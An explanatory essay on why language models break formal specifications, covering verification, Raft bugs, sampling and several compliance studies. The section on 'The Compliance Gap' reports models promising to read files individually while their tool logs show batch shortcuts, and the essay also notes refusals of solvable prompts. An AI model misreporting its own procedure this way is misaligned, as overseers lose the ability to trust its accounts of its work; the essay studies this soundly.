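# Why language models fail to respect formal specifications even when those specifications are verified

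## What a formal specification says and what verifying it proves

A formal specification defines which outputs or behaviours a system may produce, precisely enough for a program to check them. Engineers write specifications for compilers, cryptographic code, databases and network protocols, and use formal verification to prove mathematically that a system meets its specification. People now also give specifications to large language models as instructions. These may set the format of a data record, the behaviour of a function the model is to write, or the order in which the model may take actions when it operates other software.

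A language model can break such a specification even after experts have verified it. This is possible because their proof may be about the specification itself, an abstract design, or one particular program, but is almost never about the model that later reads the specification.

### Specifications as yes-or-no tests

A specification divides all possible outputs into allowed and forbidden. *Composition and Modular Verification of TLA+ specs* (2026), a post on the distributed-systems blog Metadata, defines a program's specification as a "predicate (yes/no test) on executions", where an execution is the sequence of states that the program passes through. We can write a specification as a function $\varphi$ that takes an output $y$ and returns 1 or 0, where any $y$ with $\varphi(y)=0$ is a violation. Most specifications combine several constraints, each a single checkable requirement. An output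 has to meet all of them, so a 500-line program with one wrong line gets the same 0 as a page of random characters.

A grammar is a specification of form. One for dates might consist of the rule "four digits, a hyphen, two digits, a hyphen, two digits". It accepts 2026-12-05 and rejects "5 December 2026". It also accepts 2026-99-99, because the rule doesn't restrict which digits are used.

A contract specifies code through preconditions, which callers must meet, and postconditions, which the code must satisfy in return. For a sorting function, the precondition could be that the input is a list of integers, and the postcondition that the output contains exactly the same integers in ascending order. If a caller passes in a list of names, the contract doesn't restrict what the function does.

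Temporal properties constrain the order of events. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example that authentication must precede data access. The paper treats the plan of an agent (a language model that takes actions through software tools) as a finite sequence $\pi = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$, and $\pi \models \varphi$ means that the sequence satisfies the property $\varphi$. "Authenticate, read balance, log out" satisfies the example property, but the same three actions violate it if the agent reads the balance before authenticating.

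Logicians divide temporal properties into safety properties (nothing bad ever happens) and liveness properties (something good eventually happens). *The internet discovers TLA+. Now what?* (Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with three computers that must agree on a leader. "There are never two leaders" is a safety property, and it holds in all 38 states the design can reach. The paper then introduces a typo that stops the system from doing anything, and the safety check still passes. The authentication rule is also a safety property, so an agent that refuses every request complies with it.

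### Three meanings of "verified"

In the weakest sense, a "verified" specification is one that is consistent, meaning that at least one output satisfies it. A specification that requires a reply to have at most 50 words and at least 100 words is inconsistent. Consistency shows that compliance is possible, but not that any given system will comply.

"Verified" can also mean that someone has proved a property of a design. Engineers often write designs in TLA+, a language that describes a system as a set of states and the steps allowed between them. TLC, its standard model checker, enumerates every reachable state, but only for a configuration of fixed size. The leader example has 38 states with three computers and more than a million with nine. A deductive proof covers all sizes. It needs an inductive invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every allowed step preserves. Finding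 one is so hard that, according to Metadata's *TLAPS-Bench* (2026), almost everyone relied on model checking until AI agents began writing proofs within the past year. The best AI model proved 44.3% of the benchmark's 70 hardest targets. Even a complete proof covers only the design. Mészáros and colleagues point out that nothing automatically guarantees that the code behaves like the design, and the two can diverge as programmers edit the code.

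In the most demanding sense, "verified" means that a particular program provably meets its specification. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, cite seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of C, whose machine-checked proof shows that the code does what its specification prescribes for every input. That proof took experts years, but AI has since sharply reduced the work required. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, describe Google DeepMind agents that wrote over three million lines of proof about the messaging app Signal. The proof covers the app's core cryptographic protections down to the machine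 instructions, and the proof checker Lean accepted it.

Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, wants people to stop using the phrase "formally verified software" and to name instead which properties they verified, of which object, and what they still take on trust. The advice fits here well. "The model was given a verified specification" leaves out both the property and the object, and a listener can easily supply the wrong ones. (A proof can also be valid and still miss what its author needed, which is a separate problem.)

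### A worked example: withdrawing money

Take an account with balance $b$ and an operation that withdraws an amount $a$. Its contract $C$ has two parts:

- Precondition: $0 < a \le b$.
- Postcondition: the new balance is $b' = b - a$.

If the account opens with a balance of zero or more and only withdrawals change it, the balance can never go negative. The proof is by induction. If $b \ge 0$ before a withdrawal, the precondition gives $a \le b$, so $b' = b - a \ge 0$ afterwards, and the same step applies to the next withdrawal. A verifier, a program that checks whether a proof or an output meets a formal specification, would accept this proof.

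Written out in full, the theorem is a conditional about every program $P$, where $P$ includes both the withdrawal operation and all the code that calls it:

$$\text{for all } P:\quad \text{if } P \models C, \text{ then } P \models \text{always } (b \ge 0)$$

A program that overdraws the account does not refute the theorem, because the program fails the "if" part, so the theorem implies nothing about its balance.

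A language model asked to write the banking program, with the contract in its instructions, might compare the amount with the balance in the code behind the withdrawal form but omit the comparison from the routine that collects monthly fees. That routine could then take 15 from an account holding 10. The program can also fail when every routine includes the comparison. If two requests for 80 arrive together at an account holding 100, both can pass the comparison before either subtraction happens, leaving the account at −60. The program allows other requests to run between the comparison and the subtraction, which the proof treated as one indivisible step.

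The model could instead act as the program. Suppose a bank's chat assistant has the contract in its prompt and issues a tool call (a structured request to run an external function) that withdraws 120 from an account holding 100. If the function does not check the amount, the balance falls to −20. The theorem would apply to this assistant only if someone first showed that the assistant meets the contract, which the proof about the contract does not establish.

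### The Raft protocol

Raft is a consensus protocol, a set of rules by which several computers keep identical copies of some data even when machines crash or messages go missing. The computers elect a leader, which copies each incoming command into the others' logs. *Planning for Change in a Formal Verification of the Raft Consensus Protocol* (Woos, Wilcox and colleagues) presents the first formal verification of Raft's central property, state machine safety, which means that every copy executes the same commands in the same order. The proof needed 90 invariants and about 50,000 lines. It covers the researchers' own implementation, built in the Verdi framework, and liveness is left for later work.

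*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined Verdi's Raft and two other verified systems and found 16 bugs. None were in the protocols, although the team spent more than eight months searching for protocol bugs. All eight of Verdi's bugs were in the thin unverified layer that connects the proved code to the operating system and the network. One bug crashed a server when a single system call returned only part of a client's request, which the layer didn't handle. These results are good evidence that verification works when its assumptions hold.

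But most companies run Raft implementations without such a proof. In July 2026, Lim and colleagues at the software-testing company Antithesis reported bugs in every Raft implementation the company had tested. The worst bug in HashiCorp Raft, a widely used library, resembles the pair of simultaneous withdrawals. Raft's formal specification assumes that each computer handles one event at a time, but HashiCorp's code processes heartbeats, the short messages a leader sends to show it is active, on a separate thread.

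Suppose computer A leads term 7 and is starting to record a client's command when a heartbeat arrives from computer B, which has won term 8. A's heartbeat thread raises its term counter to 8, but its main thread is still running the leader's code, so it stamps the entry with term 8 and sends it out. B sends a different entry for the same position, also stamped with term 8. The remaining computers cannot distinguish the two entries, and the copies diverge. In one test run, all three computers were in the same state after 243 commands, but one then executed a different 244th command from the other two.

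HashiCorp's two other bugs could leave a computer or the whole cluster stuck. They arose in snapshot installation and leadership transfer, features that Raft's formal specification does not cover.

Antithesis' *Verifying formal models of Raft implementations* (November 2026) describes an attempt to close this gap for HashiCorp Raft and for the Raft library of etcd, a data store. The researchers had Claude Fable 5.2 derive TLA+ designs from the source code, then reviewed the safety properties by hand. A design derived this way may not describe the code. Tolmach and Klaus recount that when a benchmark team asked Claude for a specification of etcd's Raft code, it returned essentially the one in the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with etcd. Antithesis therefore used trace validation, recording the sequence of states in the running library and testing whether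 the design permitted it.

Model checking, testing and proof attempts each exposed bugs in the code or gaps in the designs. The team patched the bugs and refined the designs until the proofs succeeded and every test run conformed. The final proofs establish Raft's core safety properties for both designs, including state machine safety and the rule that no term has two leaders. They hold only for the features the team modelled, and only with the fixes and workarounds in place. The evidence that the code follows the designs still comes from testing. Kuppe notes in *Trace Validation* that the method compares only some of a system's possible executions with the specification.

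### How a language model produces text

When a language model receives the withdrawal contract, the contract arrives as text like any other. Software splits it into tokens, units that are often part of a word, from a fixed vocabulary. Given all the tokens so far, the model computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in the vocabulary, and a function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

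$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the terms sum to one, which gives the next-token distribution. Sampling draws one token at random according to these probabilities, while greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. The software then appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the calculation for the next position.

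$T$ is the temperature, a positive number that the operator sets. Low values concentrate probability on the highest-scoring tokens, and high values spread it out. Imagine that the assistant is about to fill in the amount of a withdrawal from an account holding 100, and that only three tokens have scores worth considering:

| Next token | Score | Probability at T = 0.5 | at T = 1 | at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
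| 80 | 4 | 86.7% | 66.5% | 50.6% |
| 100 | 3 | 11.7% | 24.5% | 30.7% |
| 120 | 2 | 1.6% | 9.0% | 18.6% |

At temperature 1 the assistant overdraws the account about one time in eleven. Greedy decoding picks 80 and complies. But exchange the scores of 80 and 120, and greedy decoding overdraws the account every time. Temperature governs how often the output departs from the top-scoring token, and has no bearing on whether that token is allowed. (Softmax also never brings a finite score down to a probability of exactly zero.)

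The contract affects this calculation because the scores depend on all the preceding text, and a well-trained model will usually give 120 a lower score when the prompt forbids it. But no step in the loop evaluates $\varphi$, so the specification affects the output only through the scores.

### Requested, checked or built in

An engineer who wants the limit respected can simply request it in the prompt, and then compliance depends on the scores alone.

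The engineer can also let the model finish and then test the result. For code, the test might be a test suite, a type checker or a verifier; for the withdrawal, it is the comparison $a \le b$. This protects whatever uses the output, although the model may need many attempts before one passes. With agents, the timing of the check also matters. Dantas and colleagues allow for verification before, during or after execution, but a check that runs after the bank has paid out the money detects the violation too late to prevent it.

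The remaining option is to build the rule into generation. Constrained decoding removes the tokens that would break the specification before the software chooses one. Removing 120 from the table at temperature 1 and rescaling gives 80 a probability of 73.1% and 100 a probability of 26.9%. *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay on how developers convey their intent to code-writing models, considers such filtering workable for many syntax problems but leaves open how well it will work at scale. One difficulty is that a filter with only a grammar for numbers would allow 120 in the withdrawal example, because rejecting it requires the current balance.

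## What a model does with a specification in its prompt

Putting a specification in the prompt requires no software beyond the model itself, but it doesn't guarantee that the output will satisfy the specification. In some experiments, a formal contract made correct output more likely, but in one, a correct contract made it less likely.

### The specification as text

The specification's tokens share one sequence with the user's request, any source code and the earlier conversation. To compute its scores, the model turns each token into a list of numbers, then uses an operation called attention to repeatedly mix information from earlier positions into later ones. It processes a contract, a joke and a code comment with the same operations. Developers train models to weight instructions more heavily than other text, but that training also affects the output only by changing the scores.

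Write $x$ for the request, $s$ for the text of the specification and $y$ for a whole output of $n$ tokens. The model's probability for $y$ is a product with one factor per token:

$$p(y \mid x, s) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid x, s, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The acceptance rate, which is the probability that a single sampled output satisfies the specification, adds up these probabilities over the compliant outputs:

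$$\alpha(x, s) = \sum_{y} \varphi(y)\, p(y \mid x, s)$$

The yes-or-no test $\varphi$ appears only in the second formula, but the model computes the first, which contains the wording $s$. Two texts with the same meaning, such as "$0 < a \le b$" and "the amount must be positive and no larger than the balance", can therefore produce different acceptance rates. A proof about $\varphi$ doesn't change $s$, so the model receives the same tokens whether or not the contract has been verified.

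In the withdrawal example, suppose the scores in the earlier table (4 for 80, 3 for 100 and 2 for 120) came from a prompt without the contract, and that adding the contract lowers the score of 120 to −1. At temperature 1, the probability of an overdraft falls from 9.0% to 0.5%. Suppose the conversation also contains several past withdrawals that exceeded the balance, and that these raise the score of 120 from −1 to 1. The probability then rises to 3.5%, even though the contract is still in the prompt.

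A model can also write out a check before it answers, such as comparing 120 with 100. This often helps because later tokens depend on the comparison. But the comparison is also generated text, and nothing forces the answer to agree with it.

### When a correct contract lowered success

*Executable but Wrong* (Ding, 2026) tests models on Strudel, a language for writing music as short programs in a web browser. Musical quality is a matter of taste, but many requests include details that software can check. In one example, the user wants a loop at 120 beats per minute, with a kick drum on every quarter of a cycle (Strudel's unit of repeating time) and four bass notes per cycle within a set pitch range. The sample program compiles and plays, but it contains `late(1/8)`, which delays every kick by an eighth of a cycle.

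Ding's system, StruSpec, puts the checkable details in a formal contract covering tempo, timing, pitch range and number of notes. Its checker runs the program for a fixed number of cycles, records the exact time of each note as a fraction, and reports each constraint as satisfied, violated or unknown. The checker looks reliable, because when Ding ran 100,000 generated programs through the official Strudel software and an independent reimplementation, the two agreed on all 99,999 that finished within the computing budget.

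Four models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.6-terra, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) answered 200 requests five times each:

| Stage reached | Outputs | Share of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the output format | 3,674 | 91.85% |
| Compiled | 3,241 | 81.03% |
| Produced a complete record of notes | 2,561 | 64.03% |
| Met every hard constraint | 639 | 15.98% |

The 15.98% compliance rate combines two sets of 100 requests with very different results. Experts wrote one set, and 969 of the 970 complete records from it contained a violation. Ding attributes this to the denser constraints in the expert requests and to an interface that required exact track names. Nearly all the successes came from the other set, which Ding built from templates and which had a compliance rate of about 32%.

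A separate experiment tested whether seeing the formal contract in advance helps a model meet it. The same four models answered 200 template requests under three conditions, with 2,400 outputs in each. With the request alone, 23.17% of outputs met the contract. When Ding added the correct contract to the prompt, the figure fell to 18.67%, a drop of 4.50 percentage points (95% interval 2.29 to 6.71). With a contract extracted automatically from the request, the figure was 17.54%.

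Only 7.67% of the extracted contracts had the same meaning as the correct one, yet models given the extracted contracts did barely worse, by a difference within the margin of error. Apparently the models gained little from the content of either contract. The effects also varied widely by model and type of constraint. GPT-5.6-terra lost 11.83 points, while GLM-5.2 was almost unaffected. The correct contract raised compliance with timing constraints by 8.75 points and with pitch constraints by 4.08, but lowered compliance with tempo constraints by 15.58.

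The same kind of contract helped once a program had failed. Ding took 600 faulty programs and gave a model three attempts to repair each. One version of the feedback gave only a general failure message. The other gave a counterexample from the checker: the broken constraint, the note that broke it, the expected and actual values, the code responsible, and the constraints that the program already met. GLM-5.2 repaired 5.17% of the programs with the general message and 16.00% with the counterexample. For DeepSeek V4 Pro the figures were 4.33% and 19.17%. More than four in five programs stayed broken even with the better feedback. (Repair loops in general, in which a checker sends failures back to the model, have their own section below.)

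Ding's explanation is that the contract plays a different role before generation than after a failure. Before generation, it repeats constraints that the request already states, in a longer notation with its own units, identifiers and time ranges. The model has to reconcile the two versions and translate the formal one back into short Strudel code. After a failure, checking the program against the contract produces new information, such as "this kick starts at 1/8 and should start at 0".

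The explanation is plausible and fits the tempo result, since the contract format has separate fields for the beat, the cycle and the number of beats per cycle. But Ding proposed it after seeing the data and says that testing it would require contracts matched for length, field order and notation. The experiment also used only requests that already spelled out their constraints, so it provides little evidence about vague requests.

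*Better Specifications, Better Code* (2026) reports the opposite effect. Each model wrote a behavioural contract for a programming task, then received both the task and the contract. The share of tasks solved by the first program rose modestly for all five models tested. These contracts also contain no outside information, so repetition alone can't explain Ding's result. Writing the contract may work like an intermediate reasoning step, and a model may also translate its own phrasing into code more easily than it translates a fixed schema.

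### Executing a procedure step by step

A prompt can also give a model a complete algorithm to carry out in text. *Deterministic Compliance Failures in Large Language Models* (Kanagawa, 2026) uses a control procedure from its author's 1987 master's thesis. The procedure takes five numbers that describe how a disturbance in a machine dies away, and returns a correction to one of three controller settings.

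The procedure uses fuzzy logic, which grades from 0 to 1 how well a measurement fits a label. The model finds the table row for a measurement and reads the grade of each label in that row. If the highest grade reaches a threshold, that label determines the correction and the procedure stops. Otherwise, the procedure moves to the next stage. If two labels tie for the highest grade, the model has to process both and average the resulting row numbers, rounding up.

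Kanagawa had already rebuilt the original program in JavaScript, and used it to verify every intermediate value. This reference is a trusted program rather than a machine-checked proof, but it leaves no doubt about the right answer. Six models received the full specification as a PDF, explained it in their own words and then worked through four cases. A case counted as a pass only if the path through the stages and every value were correct. Nine of the 24 runs failed, in seven ways:

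| Failure | Runs | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Misread table | 3 | In one run, the model put 23.97% in the row for 25–30% |
| Misused threshold | 1 | The model counted a second label because its grade passed 0.7, although another label had a higher grade |
| Missed tie | 1 | Two labels shared the highest grade and the model processed one |
| Overrode the table | 1 | The model used a label with grade 0 when two others had grade 0.9 |
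| Skipped averaging | 1 | The model identified both tied labels but processed one, giving 18 instead of 15 |
| Invented a row | 1 | The model used row 19 of a table that has no such row |
| Did not stop | 1 | The model reached a valid answer, then ran another stage |

In the last of these runs, the model justified the extra stage by noting that the output format "always asks for" another value, which gave one part of the prompt more weight than another. The model that overrode the table made a similar error in a follow-up trial. It correctly wrote that the label's grade was 0, but then treated the grade as 1.0 to justify using the label.

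Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed all four cases. Three models passed three, one passed two, and Gemini Flash passed none. Sonnet's score is weak evidence that it follows specifications better than the others. The models passed 62.5% of cases overall, and if each of the six had exactly that chance on every case, at least one would get a perfect score 63% of the time. Four passes out of four are also compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true pass rate as low as 47%. Gemini Flash's result is harder to attribute to chance, because it failed all four cases again in the follow-up.

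Kanagawa argues that more cases would add little, since any failure disqualifies a system from safety-critical control. That is a reasonable engineering standard, but four cases cannot support the paper's other conclusion, that the failures come from the architecture of language models. Sonnet generates text token by token like the other models, so its perfect score, if it reflects a real difference, is evidence against the architectural explanation.

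### Agreeing to a procedure and bypassing it

Kanagawa's models could be graded on what they wrote, but when a specification governs actions, a model's text may look compliant while its actions are not. *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) studied instructions about method, such as reading each file individually instead of processing them in a batch. It compared what models wrote with the logs of their tool calls over 2,031 sessions. The six main models, including Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, all date from 2025 or earlier.

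In the main experiment, each model had 50 files to check and a tool that could process them together. Shin measured the share of files that a model read individually, so the result reflects compliance file by file rather than the share of fully compliant sessions. Under the default wording, which the paper summarises as "check these files", the share was 0% for all six models in all 60 sessions. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote in all ten of its sessions that it would follow the procedure, but bypassed it every time. Changing the temperature made no difference, which matches the earlier point about greedy decoding that less randomness doesn't help if the forbidden action has the highest score.

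But changing the instructions or the available tools often raised the share above 0%. An explicit ban on batch reading raised it to between 90% and 100% for four of the six models, but only to 10% for Llama, and GPT-4o stayed at 0%. In another experiment, removing the batch tools raised the average from 0% to 74.7%. A single corrective message mid-session restored full compliance in all 30 sessions that used the default wording.

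Compliance also varied by task. It averaged 97% when the instruction was to record a reason for each decision, but was 4% when the instruction was to mask personal data before analysing it. The masking instruction is a temporal property, like "authenticate before reading account data". The masking task offered no batch tool, so a convenient shortcut cannot explain that failure.

Shin attributes the pattern to training, in which raters see a model's text but not its tool calls, and so reward written reasons but not an invisible masking step. The study did not vary the training reward to test this. A simpler explanation for the 97% is that recording reasons only requires more text of a kind that these models readily produce.

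The paper goes further, with a theorem that the gap between promised and actual compliance is inevitable under such training. It makes three assumptions:

- The user's benefit depends only on the model's behaviour.
- The training reward depends only on its text.
- For every policy that maximises the reward, behaviour still varies once the text is fixed.

The core of the argument is sound. "I will read each file individually" can accompany 50 separate reads or one batch call, and a reward that depends only on the sentence is the same for both, so it does not favour compliance. But this does not show that training produces non-compliance, because a model that makes the promise and keeps it also earns the maximum reward. The third assumption nearly rules out such a model from the start, since its compliance never varies. A positive gap also requires training to favour the shortcut, which the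 theorem includes among its conditions. If developers reward models for what the tool-call log shows, the second assumption fails and the theorem does not apply, as Shin acknowledges.

The experiments are more useful than the theorem. They show that a model's promise to follow a procedure is poor evidence that it did. When nine people read only the text, their majority vote identified none of 15 compliant sessions. The tool-call log shows directly whether the model followed the procedure.

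### Where formal input helped

In other studies, formal text in the prompt clearly improved results. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (Fan, Tran and colleagues, 2026) uses VeriFast, a verifier for C and other languages that tracks which parts of memory a piece of code may use. VeriFast needs much more than a contract. The paper's example program, which adds one item to the end of a list, has 16 lines of code and 34 lines of annotations that guide the verifier through the proof.

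Three models had to supply the missing annotations for 303 C functions. Each function came in three versions, with its intended behaviour in plain English, in a formal contract, or in a fuller formal contract that added details such as memory allocation and limits on integers. The table gives the share of functions that VeriFast accepted:

| Input | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | Average |
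|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 26.1% | 36.0% | 11.9% | 24.6% |
| Formal contract | 24.1% | 38.9% | 25.4% | 29.5% |
| Fuller formal contract | 39.3% | 44.2% | 36.3% | 39.9% |

These models are well behind current ones, so the differences between rows matter more than the absolute scores. All three models did best with the fullest input, though the basic contract slightly lowered Claude's result. In a sample of failed functions, the team counted 236 syntax and type errors with English input and 66 with the basic contract. The contract supplied correct VeriFast notation that the model could copy. The fuller version also supplied part of the solution, since it included details that the proof needs and the English left out. Making the task easier in these ways is different from making a model follow a given set of constraints more closely.

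Dubray's *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* (July 2026) tested whether models obey the form of a specification. Seven models read about 3,000 lines of code from a restaurant's payment system and specified how the system moves from one state to the next. Each model wrote five specifications in each of three formats: a plain JavaScript function, the TLA+ language, and SAM, a more elaborate programming pattern that Dubray invented. Dubray then replayed 101 recorded steps through every specification.

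Claude Fable 5 scored 100% in all three formats. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 95.8% with the plain function, 79.6% with TLA+ and 0% with SAM. The prompt described how to connect actions in SAM, but the restaurant's code used a different convention, and Haiku copied that convention in all five specifications. Most of their logic was correct, including the two hardest rules, but none of it ran because the actions were not connected.

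The other models did not repeat this mistake, but several made different ones. Mistral's flagship model invented a function that does not exist in SAM. In TLA+, it wrote that a variable takes a new value and, in the same step, that the variable stays unchanged, with the comment "Override above". TLA+ requires both statements to be true at once, so the action could never happen. Most programming languages would run the lines in order, and the later one would override the earlier one.

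The plain function was the best format, or tied for best, for all seven models. Models scored lower with TLA+ partly because the scoring could not handle specifications that block an action instead of leaving the state unchanged. Fable's perfect score rests on only 15 specifications of a single system, and Claude models wrote that system's code. Dubray suggests repeating the test on an equivalent system written by people or another company's model, to separate skill from familiarity.

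### What could explain the mixed results

Whether a formal specification helps probably depends partly on whether it adds information. The fuller VeriFast contracts contained facts that the English descriptions lacked, and StruSpec's counterexamples contained facts about a program that did not exist when the user wrote the request. StruSpec's contracts, supplied in advance, added nothing to requests that were already explicit. The modest gains in *Better Specifications, Better Code* show that added information cannot be the whole explanation.

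A specification is probably also harder to follow when its notation is further from that of the output. A VeriFast contract is already in the language of the answer, whereas a StruSpec contract needs translation, and the model can make a mistake with each unit or identifier in it. Dubray's results are consistent with this, since models did best with the format that required the least unfamiliar structure.

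A specification is also only one of the things that affect a model's scores. In these studies, the others included the source code that Haiku copied, the answer template that kept Kanagawa's model from stopping, and the batch tool in Shin's file-reading task. Stronger models may be less affected by such things, as Fable's results suggest, but only Dubray's study included a model that strong.

No study has varied these factors separately. A better test would give the same models the same constraints in several notations, keep the length fixed, and separately vary whether the request already states those constraints. Without such a test, an engineer cannot assume that adding a formal contract to a prompt will raise compliance, and has to measure the effect for each model and task.

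## How often stated constraints are broken, and how failures multiply

A model can follow each constraint fairly reliably and still fail most specifications that contain many constraints, because an output has to meet all of them.

### The multiplication rule

Let $p_1$ be the probability that an output meets the first constraint and $p_2$ the probability that it meets the second. The probability that it meets both is

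$$P(\text{both}) = p_1 \times P(\text{second} \mid \text{first})$$

where the last factor is the probability of meeting the second constraint among outputs that meet the first. If failures are independent, meeting one constraint doesn't change the chance of meeting another, so the last factor is simply $p_2$. Repeating the argument for $k$ constraints gives the acceptance rate:

$$\alpha = p_1 \, p_2 \cdots p_k$$

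A model that meets each of 20 constraints 99% of the time meets all of them about 82% of the time, because $0.99^{20} \approx 0.82$. Other combinations work out as follows:

| Reliability on each constraint | 5 constraints | 10 | 20 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59.0% | 34.9% | 12.2% | 0.02% |
| 95% | 77.4% | 59.9% | 35.8% | 1.7% |
| 99% | 95.1% | 90.4% | 81.8% | 44.8% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99.0% | 98.0% | 92.3% |

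An engineer who wants 99% compliance with a 20-constraint specification needs about 99.95% reliability on each constraint, or one failure in 2,000.

Unless violations are independent, the rates for individual constraints only set limits on how often all of them hold together. If each of twenty constraints holds in 99% of outputs, all twenty could hold in as few as 80% of outputs, if every violation falls in a different output, or as many as 99%, if the same 1% of outputs break every constraint.

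### The Constraint Saturation Evaluation

Machine-checked tests of instruction following began in 2023 with IFEval, which has 25 types of instruction and puts at most three in a prompt. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) raised the maximum per prompt to twelve with its Constraint Saturation Evaluation, which draws on 36 types of constraint. One prompt with four constraints asks for an essay on renewable energy that avoids the letter "e", has exactly three paragraphs of at least two sentences each, uses no word longer than eight letters, and includes "solar", "carbon" and "wind".

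A deterministic program checks each constraint, so the scores don't depend on another model's judgement. The prompt generator discards known conflicts, such as six sentences of at least ten words each in a 50-word answer, but this screening doesn't prove that a compliant answer exists for the remaining prompts.

Fifteen models each received about 4,500 prompts. The design called for greedy decoding, but GPT-5.5 does not accept a temperature setting. The table shows five of the models, including the best, the median and the worst by compliance rate. The two percentages cover prompts of all lengths.

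| Model | Met every constraint | Single constraints met | Compliance first below 50% at |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (best) | 64.2% | 79.8% | 7 constraints |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 49.6% | 67.0% | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 (median) | 18.8% | 34.0% | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 12.4% | 46.4% | 2 |
| Kimi K2.6 (worst) | 7.2% | 15.5% | 1 |

Twelve of the 15 models fell below 50% at three constraints or fewer. Llama met more individual constraints than GPT-5.2 but fully satisfied fewer prompts, because its failures were spread across more of them.

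The low scores partly reflect the test's settings. Most models were limited to 4,096 tokens, including any reasoning. Claude 4.7 Opus ranked tenth under that limit and second with 16,384 tokens, and the table shows its results at the higher limit. Models also had to put their final answer between tags. When the tags were missing, the checkers graded the whole response, so a model could break a letter ban in its reasoning. Only 67% of Kimi's responses used the tags.

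The checkers were also sometimes wrong. In an audit of an earlier version with 30 constraints, Vasileva found problems with about 10% of the reported failures. For example, some models had avoided the letter "j" throughout an essay, then added a note saying so, which contained the letter. Vasileva fixed most of the problems, but the checker for ordered lists still rejects some correct answers.

### Why reliability falls as constraints accumulate

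The average rate at which models met single constraints fell steadily as prompts grew longer. Vasileva fitted the rate for prompts with one to eight constraints as

$$\text{average single-constraint rate} = 72.0\% \times 0.922^{\,k-1}$$

and the formula predicted the rates for nine to twelve constraints with an average error of 0.2 percentage points. Each added constraint thus cost about 8% of the remaining reliability. At eight constraints, models met 41% of single constraints but satisfied all eight in only 5.7% of responses.

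Compliance collapses as constraints are added, partly because multiplying many numbers below one gives a small number, and partly because each constraint becomes harder to meet alongside others. Vasileva understates the second cause by describing the collapse as a matter of arithmetic. GPT-5.5 met 98.4% of constraints that appeared alone. At that rate, the multiplication rule would give 89% compliance with all constraints when there were seven, but the actual rate was below 50%. The share of individual constraints it met fell to 83.8% with seven constraints and 53.0% with twelve.

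### Why the pooled averages do not multiply

If the rule applied directly to the average, models would satisfy all eight constraints in $0.41^8$ of responses, or less than 0.1%. The actual figure of 5.7% is about 70 times higher.

Part of the difference comes from averaging over unequal models. If one model meets each constraint 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, their average is 50%, which gives a 0.4% chance of meeting all eight constraints ($0.5^8$). But the first model would meet all eight 43% of the time, so the pair would average about 22%. Applying the rule separately to each of the 15 models in the test, then averaging, gives about 1.5%.

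The rest probably comes mostly from failures that occur together. Suppose a model runs out of tokens on half of its responses and fails every constraint, but meets each constraint 82% of the time on the other half. Its average is again 41%, yet it satisfies all eight constraints in 10% of responses. Such failures were common in the test. About half of the failures by GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro on solvable prompts were refusals to answer.

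Differences in difficulty between constraints can also raise the pooled figure, but only if easy constraints tend to appear in the same prompts. That may have happened here, because the generator rejected about 82% of random eight-constraint combinations, and those it kept were not a random sample.

Vasileva nevertheless calls the failures nearly independent, based on correlations computed for 601 pairs of constraints. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means that the two constraints always fail together. The mean was 0.067, and more than half of the pairs were within 0.05 of zero. The strongest correlations, around 0.5, were between constraints that depend on the same feature of the response. For instance, a response with the wrong number of sentences also breaks an acrostic that needs one sentence per letter.

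This supports the claim for most pairs. But eight constraints form 28 pairs, and small correlations add up. In the beta-binomial model, a standard way to describe correlated yes-or-no outcomes, a correlation of 0.067 between every pair raises the chance of meeting eight constraints, each met 41% of the time, from 0.08% to about 0.5%. The rule is a useful first estimate for one model on one specification, provided each constraint's rate is measured with the others also in the prompt.

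### Which constraints degrade fastest

Reliability fell twice as fast for structural constraints, such as exact numbers of words, sentences or paragraphs, as for lexical constraints on particular words and letters. The models got the number of paragraphs right every time when that was the only constraint, but 40% of the time over the whole test. They obeyed a ban on a particular word 98% of the time when it was the only constraint, and 90% of the time over the whole test.

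Vasileva also gave each response a partial score. A 48-word response to a 50-word target scored about 0.96, although it still counted as a violation. The gap between this score and the pass rate was widest for constraints that a model must track through the whole response. When no word could appear twice, the average partial score was 78.6%, but only 28.4% of responses passed. When the response had to follow a particular JSON structure, the two figures were almost equal. Constraints with wider gaps tended to degrade faster, with a rank correlation of −0.58 between the gap and the slope of the decline.

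Vasileva concludes that models often understand a constraint but can't maintain it. One response from Claude 4.7 Opus fits this description. The prompt asked for seven sentences whose word counts read the same in both directions. Claude drafted sentences, counted the words and corrected several errors, but its final counts were 8, 9, 12, 20, 12, 10 and 9. Llama 3.1 405B passed by repeating its first three sentences in reverse order at the end.

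The gap is generally weaker evidence because it also depends on how partial credit is scored. A word count can be missed by a little or a lot, while a JSON structure tends to be either right or wrong. The ban on a letter also doesn't fit the pattern. Its gap was 49 points, yet it kept 95% of its original pass rate in prompts with eight or more constraints.

### Planning, self-correction and retries

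Vasileva tried three ways to raise compliance, each on three models. Asking the model to plan before writing had no consistent effect, and GPT-5.5's compliance fell below 50% at fewer constraints with a plan than without one. Allowing longer output was enough on its own to help DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose compliance fell below 50% at five constraints instead of three.

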